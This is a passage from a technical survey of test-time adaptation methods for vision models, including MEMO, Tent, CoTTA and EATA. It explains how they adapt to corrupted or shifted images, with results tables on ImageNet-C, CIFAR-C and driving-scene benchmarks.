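A step against this gradient raises the scores of classes with log pₖ > −H, and raises the most probable class the most. For the uncertain prediction (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), the three scores change in proportion to +0.069, −0.035 and −0.035. If the step acted directly on the scores, the most probable class would stay the most probable, and adaptation would make the model more confident without changing any answer. In practice the step acts on the weights, so the order can change, but not necessarily in favour of the correct class. Tent relies on a batch to avoid this, because one change to the weights has to lower the entropy of many predictions.

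Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, create something like a batch from one image. Their method makes B altered copies x₁, …, x_B, averages the model's predictions for them, and minimises the entropy of the average:

p̄(y) = (1/B) Σᵢ p(y | xᵢ)

L = −Σ p̄(y) log p̄(y), summed over the classes y

Suppose the model predicts (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for one copy and (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) for another. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.39, but their average, (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), has an entropy of 0.86. The loss is low only if the predictions are confident and agree. Since the alterations should not change what the picture shows, disagreement is evidence of an error, and it can't be detected from the entropy of one prediction.

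MEMO takes one gradient step on all the weights, predicts the class of the original image, and then resets the weights. By default it also uses the normalisation mixture with N = 16. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong. The table gives mean corruption error for ImageNet-C and error in per cent for the others, so lower is better throughout. RVT is a small vision transformer designed for robustness.

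| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no adaptation | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 |
| Averaged predictions, no update | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 |
| Normalisation mixture alone | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 |
| RVT, no adaptation | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Averaged predictions, no update | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Normalisation mixture alone | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
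| MEMO | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, the normalisation mixture accounts for 5.3 points of MEMO's 6.8-point improvement. For RVT, it accounts for only 1.4 of 8.8 points, so the gradient step provides most of the gain. On a larger network pretrained on billions of Instagram images, the mixture raised the ImageNet-A error from 54.9 to 58.9 per cent, while MEMO without it lowered the error to 43.2 per cent.

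The averaging mattered less than one would expect from the argument for it. Zhang and colleagues also tried minimising the entropy of each copy's prediction separately, which rewards confidence but not agreement. RVT then scored 41.2 on ImageNet-C, against 40.6 with MEMO. Perhaps the copies already help as Tent's batches do, since one change to the weights has to suit all of them.

### Many pixels in one image

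Wang and colleagues adapted a semantic segmentation model, which labels every pixel, from scenes in the video game GTA to the real street scenes of Cityscapes. Without adaptation, the model scored 28.8 per cent on intersection-over-union, a measure of overlap. Offline adaptation to the target set raised the score to 35.8 per cent. Adapting to each image separately, with ten iterations and a reset afterwards, gave 36.4 per cent.

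Wang and colleagues describe an image in segmentation as in effect a batch of pixels, which seems to reconcile this result with their own statement that entropy needs a batch. A street scene of 512 by 1,024 pixels yields 524,288 predictions, which all depend on the same weights and usually cover several classes, such as road, sky and cars. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so these predictions are worth much less than those from half a million separate images, but still much more than a single prediction. The result doesn't show that one image is better than a whole target set, because the two versions also differed in how they ran the optimisation.

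The gain also did not carry over to another network. When Khurana and colleagues ran Tent on single images for the same shift, from GTA to Cityscapes, the score stayed at 37.6. Replacing the normalisation statistics alone lowered it to 36.7, so the entropy steps only made up for that loss.

In *Single Image Test-Time Adaptation for Segmentation*, Janouskova, Shor and colleagues (2023) trace such conflicting results to the often neglected choice of whether to update the normalisation statistics along with the weights. In their experiments, entropy minimisation worked on single images when the stored mean and variance stayed fixed and only γ and β changed. The gains were modest, with the average score on artificially corrupted GTA images rising by 0.39 points.

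Two other approaches did better on those images. Pseudo-labelling gained 2.03 points with a loss based on overlap, which gives small objects more influence, but at most 0.42 with the usual cross-entropy loss. Mask refinement gained 3.51 points. It uses an auxiliary network, trained in advance on source images, to repair distorted segmentations. The repaired segmentation serves as the pseudo-label. The segmentation model itself needs no special training.

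No method was best everywhere. On real fog images from ACDC, refinement raised the score from 32.0 to 36.0 and pseudo-labelling raised it to 35.7. On night images, pseudo-labelling did best, raising the score from 13.6 to 15.1. These scores were computed for each image and then averaged. On the standard measure, which pools the pixels of all images first, pseudo-labelling lowered the night score from 15.8 to 15.1. Janouskova and colleagues also found no single combination of learning rate and number of steps that suited every corruption and severity, and with only one isolated image, there is no information about which shift to expect.

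### One image per update, with persistent weights

Methods that work with a reset after every image can fail without it. When Zhang and colleagues kept MEMO's updated weights from one image to the next in preliminary experiments, the model tended towards predicting the same class for every image with full confidence. Such predictions minimise MEMO's loss, because all copies of an image get the same confident answer. Resetting after each image limits the model to one step in that direction.

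Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, measured how persistent weights affect newer methods at one image per update. They used a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which computes statistics within each image and so needs no batch. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent on shuffled ImageNet-C streams.

| | Reset after each corruption type | Weights kept through all 15 types |
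|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1 | 1.3 |
| EATA | 38.2 | 27.3 |
| DeYO | 42.9 | 12.5 |
| ReCAP | 46.9 | 13.9 |
| OriTTA | 49.6 | 40.8 |

Hwang and colleagues call the left-hand column "episodic", but even there a model keeps its weights for 50,000 images. MEMO and SITA reset the model after every image, so their "episodic" results are not comparable with the ones in that column.

Keeping adapted weights from one input to the next can be risky even within one corruption type. Over 100 runs on fog that differed only in their random seed, DeYO's accuracy fell below 5 per cent in 66 runs and ReCAP's in 33. Accuracy never fell that low with EATA or with OriTTA, the method that Hwang and colleagues propose.

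OriTTA adapts without estimating the target distribution from the stream. Before deployment, it generates one artificial image per class by adjusting pixels until the source model confidently assigns the image to that class. From these images and the classifier's weights, it computes an ideal position for each class in feature space. An update pulls the current image's features towards the predicted class's position, but only if they are already fairly close. OriTTA also stores one input per class and regularly pulls the features of these inputs back to their class positions. If the model assigns more than a quarter of the stored inputs to the same class, OriTTA restores the source weights.

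A method that updates on one image at a time can therefore still use other images. On ImageNet-C, OriTTA's memory can hold 1,000 inputs, which would break SITA's rules and might be unacceptable if the images are private.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) is more pessimistic about updates from single images. It reports about 0.1 per cent accuracy for all continual methods with a batch size of one, which is close to guessing, and recommends collecting several inputs before each update. On a long stream of changing corruptions, its own method scored 6.5 per cent with batches of two and 25.6 per cent with batches of four. Hwang and colleagues' results show that its claim about single images is too broad, at least for networks with group normalisation. Collecting inputs need not delay predictions, since the model can label each image with its current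 weights and update later.

Some methods hardly depend on batch size. On ImageNet-R, the method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) raised accuracy from 41.8 per cent to 43.5 with one image at a time and to 43.6 with batches of 64.

### What one input cannot reveal

A single input contains almost no information about how common the classes are. Suppose that the diagnostic model from the earlier label-shift example, trained on equal numbers of both classes, gives a new scan a 0.40 probability of disease. In a region where 80 per cent of patients have the disease, Bayes' rule changes this to

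(0.40 × 0.8/0.5) / (0.40 × 0.8/0.5 + 0.60 × 0.2/0.5) = 0.73

The diagnosis should flip, but the 80 per cent figure has to come from other patients or from outside the model. Altered copies of the scan cannot provide it, because they all show the same patient.

The same limit rules out SHOT's protection against assigning every image to one class. With one image, the average prediction is the prediction itself, so SHOT's confidence and diversity terms cancel and provide no training signal.

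A method also cannot separate the conditions from the content using only one image, because low contrast may come from fog or from a grey wall. A batch of varied images resolves this, because they all share the fog but not the wall. This is probably why batches help so much on ImageNet-C. With the same ResNet-50, Tent reached a mean corruption error of 54.4 using persistent weights and batches of 64, while MEMO reached 69.9. On ImageNet-A, which Zhang and colleagues note has no such shared corruption, Tent raised RVT's error from 73.9 to 82.1 per cent, while MEMO lowered it to 69.8.

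### The cost and safety of isolation

A method that resets after every image has to adapt from scratch each time, even if a thousand foggy images arrive in a row. With 64 copies, MEMO took 0.97 seconds per image on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.025 seconds for the normalisation mixture. Most of that time went on making the copies, which Zhang and colleagues did not do in parallel. With four copies, MEMO took 0.10 seconds and still gave a significant part of the gain. AugBN uses no gradients and ran about 2.5 times as fast as Tent on single images. For future work, Zhang and colleagues suggest saving time by adapting only when the model's first prediction is uncertain.

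In return, the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Khurana and colleagues found that online adaptation with large batches reached 81.2 per cent on CIFAR-10-C with one corruption type at a time, but 67.6 when they mixed all 15 types in one stream. AugBN with its vote scored 73.1 in both cases because it treats every image separately. It is therefore the better choice only for a mixed stream.

Adapting to each image separately also prevents one user's data from affecting another's result. Khurana and colleagues raise this as a privacy concern for services that batch images from several people. Janouskova and colleagues add that resetting the model after each image makes adaptation safe to use where rules forbid memorising any deployment data.

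A bad update also affects only one prediction, so errors cannot accumulate, but that prediction can still be worse than the source model's. In their tests on fog, Janouskova and colleagues reset the model after every image. One method, which trained for consistency between altered copies of the image, still lowered the share of correctly labelled pixels from 73.2 to 66.6 per cent.

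## Fully test-time adaptation on a stream of batches (from 2020)

Many systems process their inputs in batches, so a model often has more than one image to learn from. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, point out that servers group incoming requests because graphics processors handle hundreds of inputs together far more efficiently than one by one. The model therefore has a small unlabelled sample of the current conditions for a few milliseconds before each prediction.

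### New normalisation statistics from each batch

Nado and colleagues used that sample to recompute μ and σ in every batch normalisation layer, a one-line code change. Schneider and colleagues published the same technique in the same month, June 2020, and *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) followed in October. AdaBN, a domain adaptation method from 2016, had already replaced the stored statistics, but it computed the new ones from the entire target domain. The 2020 papers showed that a single batch is enough and that the gain on corrupted images is large.

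In Schneider and colleagues' tests, combining the statistics of batches of only eight images with the source statistics raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2 to 48.6 per cent, averaged over all severities. Using all the images of each corruption raised it to 50.7 per cent, and the benefit levelled off at about 32 images. They also tested 25 networks from a standard software library, and mean corruption error consistently fell, typically by about ten points.

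The statistics can come from an earlier batch than the one the model is predicting. Nado and colleagues stored the values from the first batch of each corruption, reused them for all later batches, and lost very little, so the benefit comes from knowing the current conditions. Frozen values also make each prediction independent of the other images in its batch, as Ioffe and Szegedy had wanted. But the statistics have to be replaced in every normalisation layer. When Nado and colleagues replaced them in only the last one, the model did worse than with no change.

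Schneider and colleagues infer that corrupted images still contain the features a network relies on, but at the wrong scale. New statistics help little when the features themselves fail. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ResNet-50 misclassifies them, the error stayed above 99 per cent.

Replacing the stored statistics with ones computed from the test batch can also make results worse. ImageNetV2 is a second set of ordinary photographs, collected in the same way as the original ImageNet test images, so its images share no distortion that new statistics could remove. In Nado and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on it fell from 62.0 to 58.3 per cent, because a batch gives a noisier estimate than the whole training set. Very large training sets can also remove the benefit. For a big network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, Schneider and colleagues saw the mean corruption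 error rise from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues found the same pattern in a model pretrained on 300 million images, and suspect that its stored statistics already reflected many of the corruptions.

### How Tent works

Wang and colleagues added a gradient step to the new statistics. Their method, Tent, proceeds as follows:

1. Before the first batch, discard the stored μ and σ of every batch normalisation layer, and freeze all weights except the scales γ and shifts β.
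2. Run the incoming batch through the network. Each layer computes μ and σ from the batch as it passes.
3. Output the predictions.
4. Compute the average entropy of these predictions and take one gradient step on γ and β to lower it.
5. Keep the new γ and β for the next batch.

Let x̂ be a normalised feature, z = γx̂ + β the layer's output and L the average entropy. The gradients for one feature are

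∂L/∂γ = Σ x̂ ∂L/∂z

∂L/∂β = Σ ∂L/∂z,

where the sums run over all images in the batch and all positions in each image. Every image contributes to the same two numbers.

Tent takes its step on each batch after making the predictions, so the first batch gets exactly the predictions that batch statistics alone would give, and the step on the last batch doesn't improve any prediction. The 50,000 images of one ImageNet-C corruption make 782 batches of 64, so hundreds of steps can still improve later predictions. Running each batch through the network a second time would let it benefit from its own step, but Tent avoids this extra computation by default.

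The scales and shifts make up less than 1 per cent of the weights. Wang and colleagues did not update the rest because, without the source data, the weights are the only record of what the model learned. When they updated all the weights, the result never beat the unadapted model. Updating only the last layer helped at first and then did harm. But updating only the scales and shifts was not the best choice on VisDA-C, where it lowered Tent's error from 56.1 to 45.6 per cent. Updating everything except the final classifier, as SHOT does, lowered it to 39.6 per cent.

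### Results on corrupted images

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, averaged over all 15 corruption types and five severities.

| | Error in per cent |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 59.5 |
| Batch statistics | 49.9 |
| Tent, online | 44.0 |
| Tent, offline | 42.3 |

Batch statistics account for 9.6 points of the 17.2-point difference between the first and last rows, and the online gradient steps account for 5.9. The other 1.7 come from finishing the updates before making any predictions. The best specially trained network in the comparison, trained on adversarial noise and stylised images, had an error of 47.4 per cent. That network was tested on unfamiliar corruptions from the first image, whereas Tent could adapt to each corruption over a long run of images.

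Lower entropy does not by itself explain the lower error. Across the corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.22 between the change in entropy and the change in the true loss. They also found that normalising with batch statistics moved the features of noisy images closer to those of clean images, whereas Tent moved them further from the clean features but closer to those of a network adapted with the true labels. The gradient steps evidently do something other than bring noisy features closer to clean ones, as normalisation does.

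Final entropy is also a poor guide to whether adaptation has succeeded. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of DeYO, a later entropy-based method, on zoom blur with one image per update. The runs ended with nearly the same entropy, 0.247 and 0.241, but accuracies of 45.1 and 34.6 per cent.

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) repeated the comparison on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Batch statistics raised average accuracy by 12.2 points and Tent raised it by 13.3, so the gradient steps added only about one point here. Their version of EATA, which skips uncertain and redundant images when it computes the gradient, gained 12.3 points, almost the same as batch statistics alone.

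The effect of adaptation varied widely around the average. On the strongest impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27.1 per cent to 63.7 with batch statistics and to 67.0 with Tent. Tent did worse than no adaptation on six of the 75 combinations, and batch statistics on seven. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the unadapted model was already at least 90 per cent accurate. The losses were small. With the mildest change in brightness, accuracy fell by 0.8 points with batch statistics and 1.1 with Tent.

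### Online and offline passes

Wang and colleagues used digit recognition to measure the effect of repeated passes over the target data. They trained the source model on SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house numbers, and adapted it to the 10,000 handwritten test digits of MNIST. The unadapted model had an error of 18.2 per cent, and using batch statistics lowered it to 15.7 per cent. The table gives Tent's error in per cent.

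| Passes over the target set | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| 100 | – | 6.5 |

After one pass, the offline version is 2.5 points ahead. The two versions differ in when they predict, and the online version labels its early batches after only a few of the 79 steps in a pass (with batches of 128). After ten passes, the difference has nearly vanished. But by the second pass the method has already seen every image, so only the one-pass result of 12.5 is online in the sense that each prediction is made before later inputs arrive.

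Further offline passes took far more computation and brought smaller gains. Going from one pass to ten lowered the error by 1.8 points, and going from ten to a hundred lowered it by another 1.7.

The adapted scales and shifts also work on images that Tent did not adapt to. Wang and colleagues adapted the model to MNIST's training images, without their labels, and scored it on the test images. The error was within 0.1 points of the error after adapting to the same number of test images. This helps online adaptation, where each step can improve predictions only for later images.

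Even with extra passes, Tent still differs from SHOT, which uses a diversity term and pseudo-labels. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, ten passes of Tent raised accuracy from 56.7 to 58.5 per cent on a shift from paintings to clip art, while SHOT reached 68.2 per cent.

### From handwritten digits to house numbers

Tent failed on the same two datasets in the opposite direction. A model trained on MNIST had an error of 71.3 per cent on SVHN, and Tent raised it to 79.8 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent expected from random guessing among ten digits. A domain adaptation method that trained on the labelled MNIST images and the unlabelled SVHN images together reached 38.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that adapting successfully to this shift requires source data, at least for now.

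Since most of the model's initial predictions were wrong, many of Tent's steps must have reinforced mistakes. But low initial accuracy cannot fully explain the extra error, because Guha Majumdar and Saha's model started slightly less accurate on strong impulse noise, and Tent more than doubled its accuracy. Rescaling the features repaired most of the damage from that noise. A network trained only on plain handwritten digits has probably never learned features that can separate a house number from a coloured background and neighbouring digits, and rescaling cannot supply them. Wang and colleagues give no result for batch statistics alone on this shift, so it is unclear how much of the extra error came from the new statistics and how much from the gradient steps.

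### Conditions of the standard protocol

By definition, fully test-time adaptation needs only an off-the-shelf model and unlabelled target inputs. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) still defines it this way. The Tent experiments also satisfy several other conditions, which have different origins.

| Condition | Origin |
|---|---|
| No source data and no labels | Definition of the setting |
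| No change to the original training | Definition of the setting |
| Each prediction due before later inputs | Online version only |
| Inputs in batches | Tent's loss and statistics |
| 64 images per batch for ImageNet-C, 128 for other classification sets | Experiments |
| Shuffled inputs | Experiments |
| Balanced classes | Corruption benchmarks |
| One corruption at one severity at a time | Experiments |
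| A fresh start for each | Experiments |

Other definitions include some of these experimental choices. Nado and colleagues assume that the test inputs are independent draws from one unknown distribution, which amounts to shuffled inputs under fixed conditions. Wang, Luo and colleagues include the fresh start in their definition of online adaptation. Liang and colleagues define online adaptation as inference on a sequence of unlabelled batches, each of which may come from a different distribution, and they don't require a fresh start. The standard Tent experiment, which is the normal case for Wang, Luo and colleagues, is a special case under this broader definition. Sreeram and colleagues call the usual ImageNet-C protocol "episodic", in the same sense as Hwang and colleagues.

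Batch statistics are informative about the corruption because the images are shuffled and the classes are balanced. ImageNet-C has 50 images of each of its 1,000 classes, so a shuffled batch of 64 contains about 62 different classes, and its images have little in common except the corruption. In a batch of only dogs, the images would also share dog features, and normalisation would partly remove them.

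Batch statistics also need the images to share a corruption. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C into one set, the improvement disappeared, with an error of 60.9 per cent against 61.1 without adaptation. Nado and colleagues found that batch statistics still improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with up to 19 corruption types mixed together. But on ImageNetV2, calibration improved while accuracy fell.

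Batch size affects the statistics and the gradient steps differently. Guha Majumdar and Saha tested six corruptions at two severities, and the table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Images per batch | Batch statistics | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| 128 | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| 512 | 83.6 | 84.8 |

Larger batches steadily improved the statistics, but Tent did best with batches of 128. With 10,000 images, Tent takes 79 gradient steps at that batch size and only 20 with batches of 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that the smaller number of steps may explain why Tent did worse with larger batches, but they did not vary the number of steps separately from batch size.

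Resetting the model for each corruption requires a signal that conditions have changed, which the setting's definition does not include. The 2022 work on continual adaptation examines Tent without this signal.

### Whether to prepare the model in training

Test-time training needs a model that has also been trained on an auxiliary task, rotation prediction. Wang and colleagues object that this approach requires choosing a suitable auxiliary task, building a network for it and balancing it against the main task, and that too much progress on the auxiliary task can harm the main one. Entropy requires no auxiliary task, because it is computed directly from the model's predictions for the main task.

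Their results on corrupted images support this case. The table gives the error in per cent at the highest severity, with offline adaptation and the same network architecture throughout.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8 | 67.2 |
| Test-time training | 17.5 | 45.0 |
| Batch statistics | 17.3 | 42.6 |
| Tent | 14.3 | 37.3 |

In this test, preparing the model for the rotation task did not even beat using batch statistics. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* argues that methods should be compared only within the same protocol, and it counts a change to the training objective as a change of protocol. By that rule the table's comparison is unequal, but it should favour test-time training, which controlled the original training when Tent did not.

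Preparation is easier to justify when entropy is unreliable. Niu and colleagues note that entropy methods need a model whose confidence is still reasonably accurate on the target data. A suitable self-supervised task can remain useful under a large shift because it takes its training signal from the input itself. Wang and colleagues concede that it can also work on a single image.

Tent also depends on choices made in training, even those made without adaptation in mind. Vision transformers, a type of image network, use layer normalisation, which normalises each image separately and so has no batch statistics to replace. Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore applied only Tent's gradient steps to a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100-C with batches of 16, Tent lowered the error on nine of the 15 corruption types but raised the average from 41.9 to 44.2 per cent, because it did so badly on noise.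 On impulse noise, the error rose from 76.9 to 97.1 per cent. With one image per batch, the average error was 62.7 per cent. The learning rate may have contributed to the higher error. Wang, Luo and colleagues used 0.001, which the Tent paper uses for batches of 128 and lowers in proportion for smaller batches.

Older networks involve a similar choice between normalisation layers. In Schneider and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a mean corruption error of 72.4. With batch normalisation, the error was 76.7 without adaptation and 62.2 with test statistics. Someone who picks the network that is more robust without adaptation could therefore pick the one that has less to gain from it.

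Preparation during training can also be combined with adaptation at test time. Training with two kinds of heavy image augmentation, DeepAugment and AugMix, lowered the ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 53.6, and adapting with batch statistics then lowered it to 45.4. This training requires no auxiliary task, and the model works with or without adaptation.

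## Adapting continually as conditions change (from 2022)

Resetting Tent whenever conditions change requires a signal that they have changed, which a car doesn't get. Qin Wang, Fink, Van Gool and Dai, who introduced CoTTA in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a car whose camera is suddenly overexposed as it leaves a tunnel. They kept the other rules of online, fully test-time adaptation, but didn't tell the model when conditions changed and never reset its weights. Methods for changing domains already existed, but they needed the source data.

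### What happened to Tent

The standard test runs through all 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, in a fixed order from Gaussian noise to JPEG compression, with 10,000 images of each. Maharana and colleagues describe 200 as a common batch size for these images, which makes 750 updates over the whole test.

The unadapted model had an error of 43.5 per cent, and batch statistics alone lowered it to 20.4 per cent. Tent reached 18.6 per cent when it reset at each known boundary. Without these resets it reached 20.7 per cent, so its gradient steps slightly increased the error compared with batch statistics alone.

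Keeping the weights helped at first. The second and third types are also kinds of noise, and Tent's error on them was lower without a reset (20.6 against 23.5 per cent on shot noise, and 28.6 against 33.0 on impulse noise). On the fourth type, defocus blur, Tent did better with a reset. By the twelfth type, contrast, its error was 20.3 per cent without resets and 12.1 with them.

The damage was far greater on CIFAR-100-C. The table gives the error rate (%) for some of the corruption types, in the order they appeared, and the mean over all 15.

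| | Gaussian noise (1st) | Defocus blur (4th) | Fog (10th) | Brightness (11th) | JPEG (15th) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.0 | 29.3 | 50.3 | 29.5 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| Batch statistics | 42.1 | 27.6 | 41.5 | 26.5 | 41.2 | 35.4 |
| Tent, no resets | 37.2 | 37.9 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 60.9 |
| CoTTA | 40.1 | 26.9 | 40.3 | 24.7 | 33.5 | 32.5 |

Tent beat batch statistics on the three noise types and then lost on all the others. One likely reason the results differ between the two datasets is that Tent trains on more wrong predictions from the start on CIFAR-100-C. With batch statistics, the model misclassifies 42 per cent of the noisy images there, compared with 28 per cent on CIFAR-10-C.

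### Error accumulation and forgetting

Tent recomputes the normalization mean μ and standard deviation σ for every batch, so only the scale γ and shift β carry information from one condition to the next. These two parameters can go wrong in two ways.

Error accumulation starts when the model mislabels some images, for example blurred dogs as cats. The entropy step makes the model more confident in those labels and, because all images share γ and β, also pushes its predictions for other dogs towards "cat". The model then labels more dogs in the next batch as cats, and the next step reinforces those errors too. This continues into every later condition unless the model is reset.

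A model can forget how to classify clear images even if every label it predicts is correct, because training only on noisy images fits its weights to noise and nothing in the loss preserves the earlier ability. DIFO++ had this problem when it adapted a model from art to clip art.

Errors can accumulate even when conditions don't change. In *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, which introduced EATA, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) shuffled all 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C into one stream, so that the mixture stayed the same throughout. Compared with the source model, Tent raised accuracy from 39.8 to 41.5 per cent at severity 3 but lowered it from 18.0 to 2.3 per cent at severity 5.

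In a changing stream, forgetting and accumulated errors make each other worse. A model that has forgotten general features makes more mistakes when the next condition begins, and then trains on them. The unadapted CIFAR-100 model gets 29.5 per cent of images wrong under brightness, a mild corruption. Tent got 70.4 per cent of them wrong after adapting to ten other corruptions. That figure alone doesn't separate the effect of forgetting from that of accumulated errors.

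Niu, Wu and colleagues measured forgetting by testing the model on the original ImageNet photographs after it adapted to each type of corruption. Without resets, Tent's accuracy on both the clean and the corrupted images fell rapidly towards zero after the first three types.

Tent does not always fail this quickly. In the CoTTA experiments on ImageNet-C, Tent's error averaged 66.5 per cent over ten orders of the corruptions, compared with 72.1 per cent for batch statistics. The length of the stream may explain the difference. Maharana and colleagues give 5,000 images per corruption type for this version of the benchmark, or 75,000 in all. Niu, Wu and colleagues used 50,000 per type, so Tent had seen 150,000 images by the end of the third type. Guha Majumdar and Saha also saw no collapse when they ran Tent through 256 batches of six changing CIFAR-10-C corruptions. When Gaussian noise returned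 after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy was 76.4 per cent, up from 74.4 per cent the first time. But that stream is short, and CIFAR-10-C is the dataset on which Tent had deteriorated least.

### How CoTTA works

CoTTA keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, which both start from the source weights. The student trains on each batch. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, and the teacher makes the predictions.

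For each input x, CoTTA first checks how confident the unchanged source model is. If its confidence is high, the teacher's ordinary prediction becomes the pseudo-label q, in the form of a probability for each class. Low confidence suggests that conditions are far from the source, and CoTTA then averages the teacher's predictions over N = 32 randomly altered copies of the image:

q = (1/N) Σᵢ f(augᵢ(x); θ′)

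Here θ′ are the teacher's weights and augᵢ is a random change to the image, such as to its colour, position or sharpness. These changes sometimes made predictions worse on images the model already handled well, so Qin Wang and colleagues use the average only when confidence is low.

The student, with weights θ and prediction p, takes a gradient step on the cross-entropy

L = −Σ q(c) log p(c), summed over the classes c.

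If q were the student's own prediction, this would be Tent's entropy loss. After the step, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

θ′ₜ₊₁ = α θ′ₜ + (1 − α) θₜ₊₁

With α at its typical value of 0.999, each update moves the teacher only a thousandth of the way towards the student, so one bad step by the student changes the teacher very little. After 750 updates, the source weights still make up 0.999⁷⁵⁰, or 47 per cent, of the teacher.

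Finally, CoTTA restores a random 1 per cent of the student's weights to their source values. For a layer with weights W and source weights W₀, it draws a mask M of zeros and ones, with a probability of 0.01 for each one, and sets

W ← M ⊙ W₀ + (1 − M) ⊙ W,

where ⊙ multiplies element by element. After 100 updates, about 37 per cent of the weights have never gone back, and after 300 only 5 per cent, so few of the student's weights can drift for long. Qin Wang and colleagues credit this step with making it safe to train all the weights, where Tent trains only γ and β.

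### What CoTTA achieved

The table adds CoTTA's parts one at a time on CIFAR-10-C and gives the error in per cent.

| | Gaussian noise (1st) | Contrast (12th) | JPEG (15th) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, no resets | 24.8 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| Averaged teacher | 27.2 | 13.1 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| With averaging over altered copies | 24.5 | 13.6 | 18.7 | 17.4 |
| With random restoration (full CoTTA) | 24.3 | 10.6 | 17.3 | 16.2 |

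Full CoTTA also beat Tent with resets (18.6), although it had no information about the boundaries between corruptions. Restoration made almost no difference on the first corruption but lowered the error by three points on the twelfth, as expected of a step that limits drift. The gain from the teacher is harder to interpret because the first version of CoTTA also differs from Tent in which weights it trains.

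Qin Wang and colleagues then made the changes gradual, raising the severity of each corruption from 1 to 5 and lowering it back to 1 before the next type began. Over ten random orders, the average error was 24.8 per cent without adaptation, 13.7 with batch statistics, 30.7 with Tent and 10.4 with CoTTA. Tent did worse on this stream than on the abrupt one, even though the images were easier, which suggests that sudden changes are not its main problem. Errors may have had more time to accumulate, because each type now took up nine stages instead of one.

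The most demanding test used driving scenes. A segmentation model trained on Cityscapes processed 400 ACDC images each of fog, night, rain and snow, one image at a time, and then repeated the sequence nine more times. Every round used the same images, so any decline in the scores must come from changes in the weights. The scores measure overlap in per cent, so higher is better.

| | Fog, round 1 | Fog, round 10 | Night, round 1 | Night, round 10 | Mean of all rounds |
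|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.1 | 69.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 56.7 |
| Batch statistics | 62.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 52.0 |
| Tent | 69.0 | 61.8 | 40.2 | 29.8 | 52.3 |
| CoTTA | 70.9 | 70.8 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 58.6 |

Tent never helped much here, and its performance declined steadily. The comparison puts Tent at a disadvantage because this network is a transformer with a single batch normalisation layer. CoTTA stayed about two points better than no adaptation for all ten rounds but hardly improved from one round to the next. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022) reports that on DomainNet, a set of photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, CoTTA kept improving over repeated cycles while Tent quickly deteriorated.

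Later work has changed both of CoTTA's safeguards. Maharana and colleagues point out that random restoration treats all weights as equally important, whereas the later method PETAL restores only those that matter little to the model's predictions. The averaged teacher also has limits. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that on a much longer stream, 100 loops of CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA eventually fell behind the paper's own alternative, even with α raised to 0.9999.

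### Selecting inputs and protecting weights

EATA, also from 2022, adapts the model without a second network. Like Tent, it trains γ and β by minimising entropy, but it learns only from selected inputs and penalises changes to the weights that matter most to the source task.

The selection follows from an experiment in which Niu, Wu and colleagues adapted a model to different portions of the test images, sorted by entropy. Images with low entropy contributed most, and adding those with very high entropy made the result worse. EATA therefore gives each image the weight

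s(x) = exp(E₀ − H(x)) if H(x) < E₀, and 0 otherwise,

with the threshold E₀ at 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes. For the 1,000 ImageNet classes, E₀ is 2.76. A prediction with entropy 1 gets a weight of 5.8, one with entropy 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with entropy 3 has no influence. EATA also skips an image if the prediction for it is too similar to the running average of the predictions it has already learned from.

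On the strongest Gaussian noise, the entropy filter, which leaves out images with uncertain predictions, lowered the error from Tent's 71.6 per cent to 65.7 and cut the number of images used for training from 50,000 to 26,694. Also skipping similar images cut that number to 19,121 but lowered the error only slightly further, to 65.0 per cent.

The penalty is a second term in the loss,

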